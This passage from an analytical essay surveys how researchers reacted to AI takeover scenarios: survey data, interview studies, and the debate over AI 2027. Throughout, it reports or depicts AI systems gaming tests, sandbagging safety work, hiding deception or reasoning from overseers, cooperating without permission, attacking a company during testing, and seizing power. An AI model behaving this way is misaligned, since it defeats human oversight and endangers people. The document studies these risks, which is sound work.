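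Resistance wouldn't necessarily make the transition safe either. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause the most important upheavals, through political conflict and sudden reversals. His argument is a reason to doubt that people will lose control in one smooth decline, but also a reason to worry about social conflict.

Some people's estimates of the risk depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. In a LessWrong discussion of MIRI's *The Problem*, one commenter guessed that takeover would be about three times less likely if people had three years to work with nearly human-level systems before those systems became obviously superintelligent. This is one person's guess, but it shows that much of the disagreement about danger can come from disagreement about speed.

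One reply is that people may waste the time. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), Kendiukhov argued that people who worry about AI pay too little attention to scenarios in which humans respond with extreme incompetence. One of his examples is a real mistake at OpenAI. OpenAI had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, but a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model to write the most explicit text it could, whatever the prompt. The team was asleep and noticed only after the training run finished.

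The episode is good evidence that capable people make careless mistakes. But the result was obvious as soon as the team looked, whereas the systems in Christiano's story are dangerous because they look fine to the people checking them.

### Nothing to point at

Researchers also complain that they can't tell what would count against a story with no clear point of failure. The first part of *What failure looks like* predicts growing wealth, vague unease and honest disagreement about whether things are going well. A world that was never heading for catastrophe could look the same. Christiano later said in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, that you could cut almost any one of his points and some risk would remain. That makes his case less vulnerable to a single mistake, but also harder to test.

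Kulveit and colleagues call for more research and data collection. Economists could track, for example, the share of national income that people earn from work. A falling share would support the economic part of the account, though it could fall for other reasons.

The stories about training are easier to check because their claims are about how AI systems behave, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 bears on several of them. According to Cotra's summary of the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, the agents had "developed a universal cheat" for their tests. That fits the first step in both Ngo and colleagues' account and Cotra's story, in which systems pursue the score instead of the task. The agents also cooperated without permission, as Karnofsky had assumed AI systems might, although they all belonged to one company.

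Other parts of the incident fit these stories badly. Alex tries to appear safe in the laboratory, hides its deception of its raters, and tries to seize power only when it expects to win. The OpenAI agents attacked a company that could detect them, long before they had any chance of escaping human control. The attack came during a test, whereas Ngo and colleagues and Cotra placed the loss of control after deployment. They had called the clean break between training and deployment a simplification, and the incident suggests that this simplification matters, because systems can do real damage before anyone decides to release them.

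The agents' clumsiness is only weak evidence that later systems will be clumsy too, because a system that was good at waiting would not have caused an incident to investigate.

Part of Critch's second version, in which software does the engineers' work before the managers', has also come true. AI now writes most of the code at the companies that develop it. But those companies still employ thousands of researchers, whereas in his story nearly all the human workers are gone within a few years.

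### Are the gradual stories too reassuring?

People who expect a fast takeoff have the opposite complaint. They worry that listeners who hear that control will slip away over decades may think there is plenty of time to act, and may watch the economy for signs of trouble when the danger is in a single company's data centre. If Yudkowsky is right that an AI would wait until it could hide everything, these listeners would see no warning.

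Christiano accepted that his picture depended on how fast AI improves. The faster it improves, the less time companies everywhere have to adopt it, and with a fast enough takeoff his expectations "start to look more like the caricature". He thought the same basic problems would then arise inside one AI laboratory. The version that takes several years also frightened him, partly because people who deal promptly with every small failure may never see a medium-sized one that would scare them into stronger measures, and the next failure may be too big to recover from.

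Karnofsky expected some warning signs but doubted they would be enough. He wrote that civil wars and revolutions usually have warning signs too, yet people quickly start fighting when they see a chance to win together.

Some people have moved away from the gradual view. A member of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, wrote in *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) that Christiano's story used to be his default picture of how AI would go wrong, except that he expected systems to start scheming much earlier. He now expected a more chaotic catastrophe.

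Cotra raised the most practical worry about reassurance. She thought that training on human ratings, with obvious precautions, would probably be enough to stop models from insulting people, encouraging self-harm or deleting a company's code. Companies will try hard to solve these problems because they can't sell a model until they do. But a model could behave well in all these ways and still take over if it could. Researchers who came to safety through the cleaning robot might therefore make steady progress on the problems they can see and reasonably think the job is nearly done.

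## What surveys and interviews show about researchers' reactions

Most machine learning researchers have never published an opinion about the story of an overnight AI takeover. The critics who wrote essays against it and the advocates who answered them were a small and unusually interested group. To find out what the rest think, people have emailed questionnaires to thousands of authors, interviewed researchers individually, and asked a few dozen to rate essays about AI risk.

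### Two early polls

The highly cited AI researchers who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey in 2012 and 2013 gave a median chance of only 5 per cent that superintelligence would arrive within two years of human-level AI, and 50 per cent that it would arrive within thirty. The survey also covered three other groups, including people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence. The medians for all 170 replies were 10 and 75 per cent, so the results depended heavily on who was surveyed. The question didn't cover self-improvement or takeover, and two years is much longer than the overnight takeoff some stories describe.

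In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published a rival poll in *MIT Technology Review*. He wrote to 193 Fellows of the AAAI, the society that had convened the 2009 panel, gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and asked when we would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never. Etzioni concluded that the experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

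The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, and that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its being near. They added that more than half of the people in Müller and Bostrom's survey had given at least a 15 per cent chance to human-level AI turning out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

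They were right about the question. Etzioni's longest option also grouped people who expected superintelligence in 30 years with those who expected it in 300. His poll is decent evidence that leading AI scientists thought superintelligence was far off, which was the attitude behind Ng's joke about Mars, but it doesn't show whether they thought the danger was absurd.

### A plainly worded argument

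The best evidence on researchers' views of the intelligence explosion comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed authors at the main AI conferences four times. The 2016 survey had 352 participants, and the 2022 survey had 738. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a later survey with 2,778 participants.

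Grace and colleagues asked respondents how likely they found a two-sentence argument to be "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that over less than five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. Respondents chose from five answers, ranging from "quite unlikely" (0–20%) to "quite likely" (81–100%).

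They also asked what would happen after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the answers from the first three surveys.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered the question on the explosion argument | 232 | 386 | 299 |
| Median view of the argument | about even | about even | about even |
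| Share who chose "about even" or higher | 51% | 54% | 53% |
| Median chance of dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Median chance that AI is vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

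The shares in the third row are easy to misread because the people in the middle can be counted with either side. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey, reports that 12 per cent of researchers thought the argument quite likely to be correct, 17 per cent likely, 21 per cent about even, 24 per cent unlikely and 26 per cent quite unlikely. About half (50 per cent because of rounding) therefore gave the argument at least even odds, while 71 per cent gave it even odds or worse.

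Still, only about a quarter chose the lowest option, so most researchers who read this version of the argument did not treat it as ridiculous. The version was mild, because respondents had to assume that AI was already doing nearly all research, the loop took years, and the word "could" made it easier to agree. Grace and colleagues did not mention microscopic machines, a takeover or one system winning out over the rest.

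Researchers were more doubtful about rapid change. They put the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI at 10 per cent, close to the 5 per cent that the most-cited authors had given a decade earlier. Grace and colleagues concluded that the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but thought there was a substantial chance of one.

### Who answered

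AI Impacts emailed its 2023 survey to 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 15 per cent of the people reached answered at least one question. The response rate was 21 per cent in 2016 and 17 per cent in 2022. Low response rates bias the results only if non-respondents hold different views from respondents. If, hypothetically, only 30 per cent of non-respondents would have given the explosion argument even odds or better, compared with 53 per cent of respondents, the true figure for the field would be about a third. Non-respondents could equally be more worried than respondents.

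In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace wrote that various misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the surveys were, perhaps partly because she had described one survey too briefly. A response rate of 15 per cent is fairly ordinary for a survey this large.

Sampling error is a smaller problem. With about 300 respondents, the percentages could easily be six points too high or too low, so the differences between 51, 54 and 53 per cent are not evidence of a real difference in opinion.

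### What seven years of progress changed

Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, AI went from winning at Go to writing essays and computer programs. Researchers responded by bringing forward their median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 14 years, with almost all of that change coming between 2022 and 2023. Their opinion of the intelligence explosion argument did not change, though each answer option covered 20 percentage points and could have hidden a small shift. Grace and colleagues also recruited from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, but found no sign that this affected the answers much.

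This is some evidence against the view that better AI systems were bound to persuade researchers that an intelligence explosion would happen. It is less informative about the gradual failure stories, which spread in the same years, because most of them do not involve an explosion.

Fear of disaster did not rise steadily either. In 2022, 48 per cent of respondents put the chance of HLMI having extremely bad results, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more. By autumn 2023, after ChatGPT and the Statement on AI Risk, the figure had fallen to 38 per cent. On a more direct question about extinction, the median answer was 5 per cent in both years.

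### Small changes of wording

Grace and colleagues often gave different versions of a question to different people at random, which makes their surveys the best test so far of how framing affects these researchers' answers. Researchers asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2047, while those asked about every *occupation* gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, and Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. Among those asked about tasks, researchers who named a year for a given probability put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

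Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 people for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. They asked another 661 people for the probability that *human inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The median was 10 per cent and the mean 19.4 per cent.

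The second group should have given a lower answer, because every disaster caused by uncontrollable AI is also one caused by advances in AI, and the wider question covers wars and engineered viruses too. The researchers committed the conjunction fallacy, as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters did. The gap is too large to be sampling error, and it appeared in 2022 as well.

Researchers found the disaster more believable when Grace and colleagues named losing control of AI as the cause. They used a neutral phrase with no plot, unlike Yudkowsky's story of diamondoid machines. But the result counts against the idea that researchers are put off by any mention of losing control.

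### Worry without a change of work

Researchers seem most doubtful of the claim that AI will seek power. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely it was that some of the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. More than 80 per cent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. They rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely, and it was the only trait whose median rating fell below an even chance.

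The surveys also include a summary of Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". This argument includes the overnight story's claim about goals but not the rest of that story. Of the respondents in 2023, 54 per cent called this problem very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems.

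A researcher may also distrust other people's reasons for worrying. About 55 per cent of those who answered a question about this said that concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

The fourth survey took place in December 2024, and its results appeared in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reported that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The 50 per cent date for HLMI moved earlier again, to 2042. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe loss of power doubled to 10 per cent.

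That doubling overstates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers, and a median can jump from 5 to 10 when a modest number of them change their minds. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Researchers also remained evenly divided over the pace of AI, with 34 per cent preferring faster progress, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent the current speed. The survey probably under-represents people at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

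Of these researchers, 83 per cent said false information such as deepfakes deserves "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 46 per cent said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study with an open-ended question, in which only about 3 per cent of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern. A person can put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent when asked and still worry mainly about something else.

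The newest figures are weaker evidence. In early October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, including papers that had not been peer reviewed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3 per cent found it somewhat plausible, and only 7.8 per cent found it not at all plausible. About a quarter thought AI could already improve itself. The sample is small, and "plausible" is a weaker word than "likely". AI agents had also broken into real companies' computers that summer, so the respondents may have been reacting to that news rather than to any argument.

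### Conversations

Surveys record opinions but usually can't show what changed them. Vael Gates tried to find out by interviewing 97 AI researchers in early 2022, most of them authors at the big machine learning conferences. Gates asked each researcher about the future of AI and then presented arguments for worrying about it. The main example was an AI that runs a company and has to report to its human overseers, with no fast takeoff involved. The AI might mislead the overseers if honesty got in the way of its task, and it would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

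Five to six months later, Gates asked the interviewees whether the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 51 per cent said yes. ChatGPT had not yet been released, so it could not have influenced their answers. But there was no comparison group, people are not always good judges of what has influenced them, and someone who came away less worried could also have said yes. Talking for an hour with a patient interviewer who answers your objections is also very different from reading an essay. The result shows that many researchers will take the subject seriously in conversation, but we can't tell how much of that was due to the example.

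Marius Hobbhahn, who was then finishing a doctorate in machine learning and later founded Apollo Research, drew on less systematic evidence. In 2022 he wrote up his impressions from talking about AI safety with, by his estimate, between 100 and 200 academics. He found many of them interested, but advised against opening with extinction. He suggested starting with a technical problem, such as how little anyone understands about what happens inside a neural network, and working up from there. He was in a good position to notice what put academics off, but he kept no tally, as his wide estimate suggests, and he was judging his own conversations.

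In 2025 Severin Field published a survey of 111 AI experts, who fell into two camps. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Yet 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

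Field took this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better. That may be right, but scepticism could also explain the unfamiliarity, since people do not usually read much about a subject they find unconvincing. Many of these experts had never met the arguments for takeover in any detail, which weakens the picture of the typical sceptic as someone who has studied and rejected them.

### Eight texts and 28 readers

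Only one of these studies compared different ways of making the case for AI risk. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) gave eight essays and talks to about 28 randomly selected authors from three leading machine learning conferences. Each person went through all eight, which took about three and a half hours, and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

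Four of the texts came from well-known AI researchers. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, argued in *More is Different for AI* that larger systems often behave in new ways, with no sign of this in smaller ones. Sam Bowman, who works on language processing, urged his colleagues to engage with safety. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, answered common objections. Russell's piece was the essay that AI Impacts summarised in its surveys. Gates gave a talk about the 97 interviews, and Paul Christiano gave one about current research on making AI do what people intend. Ajeya Cotra's essay explained why that could be hard with modern deep learning. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, gave a talk on the risk that AI systems will seek power at humanity's expense.

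The table gives each text's place, with an equals sign where Gates and Burns treated several as level.

| Overall | Author | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steinhardt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Gates | 2 | 2= | 2 |
| 3 | Bowman | 3= | 2= | 3 |
| 4 | Schulman | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| 5 | Russell | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| 6 | Christiano | 6= | not ranked | 4= |
| 7 | Cotra | 6= | 6= | 4= |
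| 8 | Carlsmith | 8 | 6= | 8 |

Gates and Burns concluded that machine learning researchers preferred texts that were written for them, usually by other machine learning researchers, and that were more technical and less philosophical. In their comments, the readers asked for realism and empirical evidence. They disliked speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk.

This supports Hobbhahn's advice, but it fits less well with the idea that talking about deep learning keeps AI risk from sounding like science fiction. Cotra's essay is entirely about deep learning. The essay compares a company training a neural network to an eight-year-old who has inherited a fortune and must hire an adult to run it, with no good way of telling the honest candidates from the flatterers and the schemers. The readers found it about as informative as Russell's and Schulman's pieces, but it tied for last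 in how much they agreed with it.

One explanation is that Cotra was writing for the general public. Gates and Burns told the readers they could skip her section on how deep learning works. An analogy that helps a newcomer may strike an expert as a substitute for evidence.

Steinhardt's success is even harder to explain simply. Readers said they disliked philosophical approaches, yet the selection from his series defends thought experiments as a guide to future AI. Its last part discusses deceptive alignment, which is also the danger of Cotra's schemers, but readers rated Steinhardt's text at the top and Cotra's near the bottom. Steinhardt, however, presented deceptive alignment as one of the strange failures that researchers should expect and study, and he hardly mentioned catastrophe.

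That makes his high score hard to interpret. A reader could agree with his whole text and still think the risk of extinction negligible. Cotra and Carlsmith scored lowest for agreement and argued most directly that AI could be catastrophic, so readers may have been rejecting that conclusion. Gates and Burns did not ask how much each text had changed readers' minds, and the mildest text has an advantage when people rate how much they agree.

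Readers could also see the authors' names, and prominent AI researchers took four of the top five places. Readers who asked to hear from AI researchers may have given them more credit than others for the same words. There are two exceptions. Christiano, a machine learning researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, came sixth. Gates, who was not an AI researcher, came second, although the readers knew that Gates was running the survey, and the talk was about the opinions of people like them.

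Everyone also received the texts in the same order. Readers reached Carlsmith and Cotra after Russell, Bowman and Steinhardt, and might have judged the later arguments against the earlier ones. Tiredness alone can't explain the low scores, because Gates's talk came later still and scored higher. The sample was also small. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates 5.4, and one reader of the study calculated that a gap of that size would often arise by chance. The difference between the top and bottom of the list is more reliable than the exact order.

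### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies gave a fast story to some researchers and a gradual one to others. None of the eight texts tells the overnight story, and the argument in Carlsmith's talk, which came last, doesn't depend on a sudden leap. So the ratings can't show that researchers prefer gradual stories, though people often cite them in support of more moderate messages.

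*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) collected estimates from the audience before and after an event at Harvard, with a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe loss of power was already 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. Some of that gap may come from changes to the question and from the two years between the surveys, but much of it is probably because people who worry about AI go to events about it. The study is therefore of little use for learning what would change a sceptical researcher's mind.

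A better experiment would use two stories with the same length, training methods and ending, both credited to the same author or to none. People would lose control within days in one story and over ten years in the other. The experimenters would assign researchers to a story at random and ask them to estimate the risk before reading it. Some months later, they would ask for the estimates again and whether the researchers had changed what they work on. A third group could read something unrelated, to account for the effects of whatever AI companies did in the meantime.

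An experiment comparing the two stories wouldn't have to be very large. In Gates and Burns's study, ratings of how much readers liked the top two texts had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. If average ratings of the two stories differed by half a point on the same scale, experimenters would need about 75 readers per story for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a small change in belief would take more readers, but AI Impacts already gets answers from well over a thousand researchers at a time and assigns them questions at random.

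## How researchers received AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a fast-takeoff scenario that researchers debated in public. It describes, month by month, how a company automates its own AI research, reaches superintelligence within a year and, in one of two endings, loses control of it. Daniel Kokotajlo led the project. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he had written internal reports at OpenAI about how the race to human-level AI might unfold, and left because he feared the company was acting recklessly.

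Kokotajlo had four co-authors. Eli Lifland was a forecaster with a strong record, Thomas Larsen had done safety research at MIRI, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team worked out the story one period at a time, then threw the first version away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the choices of companies and governments. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken part in them. The team also got comments from more than 100 people.

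### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

In AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain stands in for whichever AI company leads. In early 2026 it uses its model Agent-1 to make algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster. By January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace, and in February Chinese spies steal the model. In March Agent-3 becomes a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. By September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. In December, nine months after the superhuman coder, Agent-5 is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

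Kokotajlo and his co-authors measure the acceleration with a multiplier. A multiplier of 10 means the company makes ten weeks of algorithmic progress in one week. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The rest comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate, so overall progress is only about five times faster when the multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027.

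The multipliers allow for bottlenecks like those that Chollet and other critics had raised. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human coder sped up 30 times. They make algorithmic progress only four times faster, because people still choose most of the experiments and everyone has to wait for the results. By September 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times faster than people, but progress is only about 50 times faster because the company doesn't have enough computing power for the experiments.

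Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) published the reasoning behind these dates in *Takeoff Forecast*. They estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help and with a fixed stock of computers. They then ran a simulation in which AI increasingly speeds up that work. The table gives their medians, with 80 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Forecast date | Date in the story |
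|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no time at all | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence at everything | 2,000 | | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

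At a steady 25 times the human pace, 19 years of work would take about nine months. In the simulation it takes about four, because the multiplier rises towards 250 as the work proceeds.

The forecast's ranges matter more than its medians. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that one step would take people between 2.4 years and a million years, which means they knew very little about it. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". AI 2027 gives one date for each milestone, and its story reaches superintelligence four months before their median date.

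### Two endings

Agent-4 goes wrong in training much as Cotra's Alex did, because OpenBrain can check honesty only in areas with clear right answers. It comes to treat the company's rules as a nuisance. Its overseers become suspicious when adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves its work on some safety problems, as though it had been deliberately doing that work badly. An employee leaks the overseers' warning to the *New York Times*, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using the model.

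In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals, and Agent-5 wins officials' trust by giving excellent advice and lobbying well. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart then persuade both countries to start an arms race and build special zones full of robot factories. They end the arms race with a peace treaty that puts a joint successor, loyal to neither country, in charge. In 2030 this successor spreads a dozen biological weapons without causing alarm, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt the survivors.

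In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers cut the links between copies of Agent-4 and question them separately, and they contradict one another. OpenBrain shuts the model down and goes back to systems that reason in readable English. It still reaches superintelligence in April 2028, but this time the system does what it is told, so a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the most powerful technology in the world. Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommended neither ending. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible, and found it harder to write a good outcome from the same starting point.

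### What remains of the overnight story

Like the earlier stories, *AI 2027* has a feedback loop of self-improvement, an AI that takes over, and the sudden death of nearly everyone. Its AI goes from superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months, which is slower than an overnight takeoff but far faster than in Christiano's or Critch's stories. The main difference is that the AI wins without molecular machines, because by the time it attacks it already runs the factories, advises the politicians and controls the weapons. Kokotajlo had defended much the same route to takeover in a 2023 argument with titotal about nanotechnology.

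AI 2027 only faintly echoes Drexler's ideas about nanotechnology. In a note on how fast a robot economy might grow, Kokotajlo and his co-authors imagine an artificial alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. They call such growth hard to predict, and the plot doesn't depend on it.

People in *AI 2027* also get warnings and a chance to stop, through a committee's vote. In Yudkowsky's older story, nobody outside the project knows anything until it is too late. *AI 2027* also replaces his lone program with a company whose competitors are a few months behind, and fear of those competitors drives most of the bad decisions.

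For a machine learning researcher, the most unusual feature of AI 2027 is probably its technical notes. One covers "neuralese", a method in which a model passes its intermediate calculations back to itself without first turning them into words. This lets it carry far more information from one step to the next, but people can no longer read its reasoning. Kokotajlo and his co-authors cite work on the idea at Meta, explain why the leading companies had apparently not adopted it, and predict that it will be worthwhile by April 2027. They add that the story would be much more optimistic if AI systems still reason in mostly faithful English when they automate research. A researcher can therefore reject one technical assumption and see how much of the plot depends on it. This was hardly possible with the overnight takeover.

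### Machine learning researchers react

Yoshua Bengio highly recommended reading AI 2027 in a comment that appears on the scenario's own web page. He thought this kind of writing could help people notice important questions, though "nobody has a crystal ball". He praised the exercise without committing himself to its dates or either of its endings.

Ali Farhadi, the chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told the *New York Times* that the forecast did not seem to rest on scientific evidence or on how AI was developing. Nathan Lambert, who trains openly published language models at the same institute, argued that progress would be slower. Farhadi's criticism is stronger against the second half of the story than the first, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors based the part up to the end of 2026 largely on existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They warned that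 everything after it was much less certain.

It is unclear how many researchers agreed with either side. Field and colleagues wrote that *AI 2027* had gained traction among AI researchers, and Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reported that it had made waves among them and that Vice President JD Vance had read it. But a text can also get this kind of attention from researchers who argue against it.

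The most developed alternative to *AI 2027* was "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. People soon treated the essay as the opposite of *AI 2027*, though Narayanan and Kapoor did not write it as a review. Kokotajlo and Lifland debated them, and the AI Futures Project then replied in writing with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

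Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that the effects of AI depend on how people use it, and that people adopt new technology slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. They had studied about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals had good reason for caution, since one widely used sepsis detection tool missed two-thirds of cases.

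Kokotajlo's group answered that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. They cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, while official tools for the same purpose were still poor. The comparison is a little unfair, because a doctor who asks a chatbot for advice still makes the decision, and Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about handing the decision over. The group's better answer was that only AI companies, governments and armed forces have to adopt AI early for their story to work. AI companies face little regulation when they use their own models for research. The group accepted that factories would be harder to change, and the race ending depends on a great many of them.

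Narayanan and Kapoor also expected hard limits on how fast AI can learn in the real world. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop because nobody could safely let them learn by crashing, and AI that learns about medicine or economic policy will need slow experiments on people. Kokotajlo's group argued that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the delay must come from how inefficiently current AI systems learn. This is a good reason to doubt that the limit is permanent, but it doesn't show how soon AI will overcome it, and the teenager has already spent about sixteen years learning how objects and people move.

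The two sides disagreed less about self-improvement than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment of breakthrough. Kokotajlo's group agreed that there would be no such moment, because their curves are continuous, though very steep. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that a flood of papers might lock the field into established ideas, as it may already have done with the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Kokotajlo's group accepted this as a possible risk.

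Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed more sharply with Kokotajlo's group about what machines could eventually do. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Davis, objected to treating intelligence as a single scale. Kokotajlo's group replied that size isn't a single scale either, yet everyone can see that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because much of what decides an election is chance. Kokotajlo's group agreed that forecasting was a good example, but noted that it had improved several times since the 1980s and that someone at each earlier stage might have thought it had reached its limit.

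Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discussed, and thought that estimates of its probability had no sound basis. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past AI takeovers to use in the same way. Kokotajlo's group compared the situation to early 2020, when some people thought a global pandemic too speculative to prepare for. They admitted that other scares, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, had come to nothing. The analogy therefore supports preparing under uncertainty but doesn't help estimate the probability.

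Both sides accepted that auditing and monitoring AI systems are useful. Kokotajlo's group thought these controls would work only while AI stays near human ability, although in their own slowdown ending, mediocre controls gain enough time for people to survive. The group also noted that Narayanan and Kapoor were willing to give existential risk some weight in policy. The main remaining disagreement between the two sides is whether AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within about two to ten years.

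### Fan fiction and a steep curve

*AI 2027* had critics outside machine learning, including the linguist Emily Bender, who had mocked it on her podcast. In *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*, Bender (2025) argued that the scenario borrows its world from Nick Bostrom and his admirers, as fan fiction borrows someone else's characters. She did not object to fan fiction, but she thought this example pretended to be original and factual, and made sense only to people who already knew the imagined world.

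Bender's description fits the last part of the story, in which the reader has to accept a superintelligence that outwits two governments. It fits the early part much less well, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors explained their assumptions about research speed at length, and a reader who has never heard of Bostrom can check them. Bender also thought the polished web page was a deliberate attempt to influence policymakers. Kokotajlo's group said it was trying to predict accurately and wasn't recommending the events it described, but an honest forecaster can still hope that politicians read the forecast.

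titotal, the physicist who had investigated diamondoid bacteria, ignored the plot and took apart the model behind the date of the superhuman coder. Much of that model rests on METR's finding that the tasks AI can complete keep doubling in length. Kokotajlo and his co-authors allowed for the possibility that the doublings themselves get faster. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last. As when *r* is above 1, the curve becomes infinite in a finite time, here 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months, whether AI can do one-minute tasks today or one-hour tasks. Anyone who assumes such a curve has largely fixed the answer before looking at the data.

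According to the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland had already added an analysis of this assumption in May 2025 and lengthened his forecast somewhat. In July the group moved the model's median a year and a half later. In December it corrected a graph on the *AI 2027* page because it had generated the original curve incorrectly. These changes were embarrassing for a project that had advertised its numbers, but critics could find the faults only because the group had published its model. The overnight story had no calculation for critics to check.

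Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic of language models, also criticised the scenario. According to a comment under titotal's critique, Kokotajlo's group had given Marcus the full draft and background research beforehand, so unfamiliarity with the argument is unlikely to explain his scepticism.

### How the forecast did

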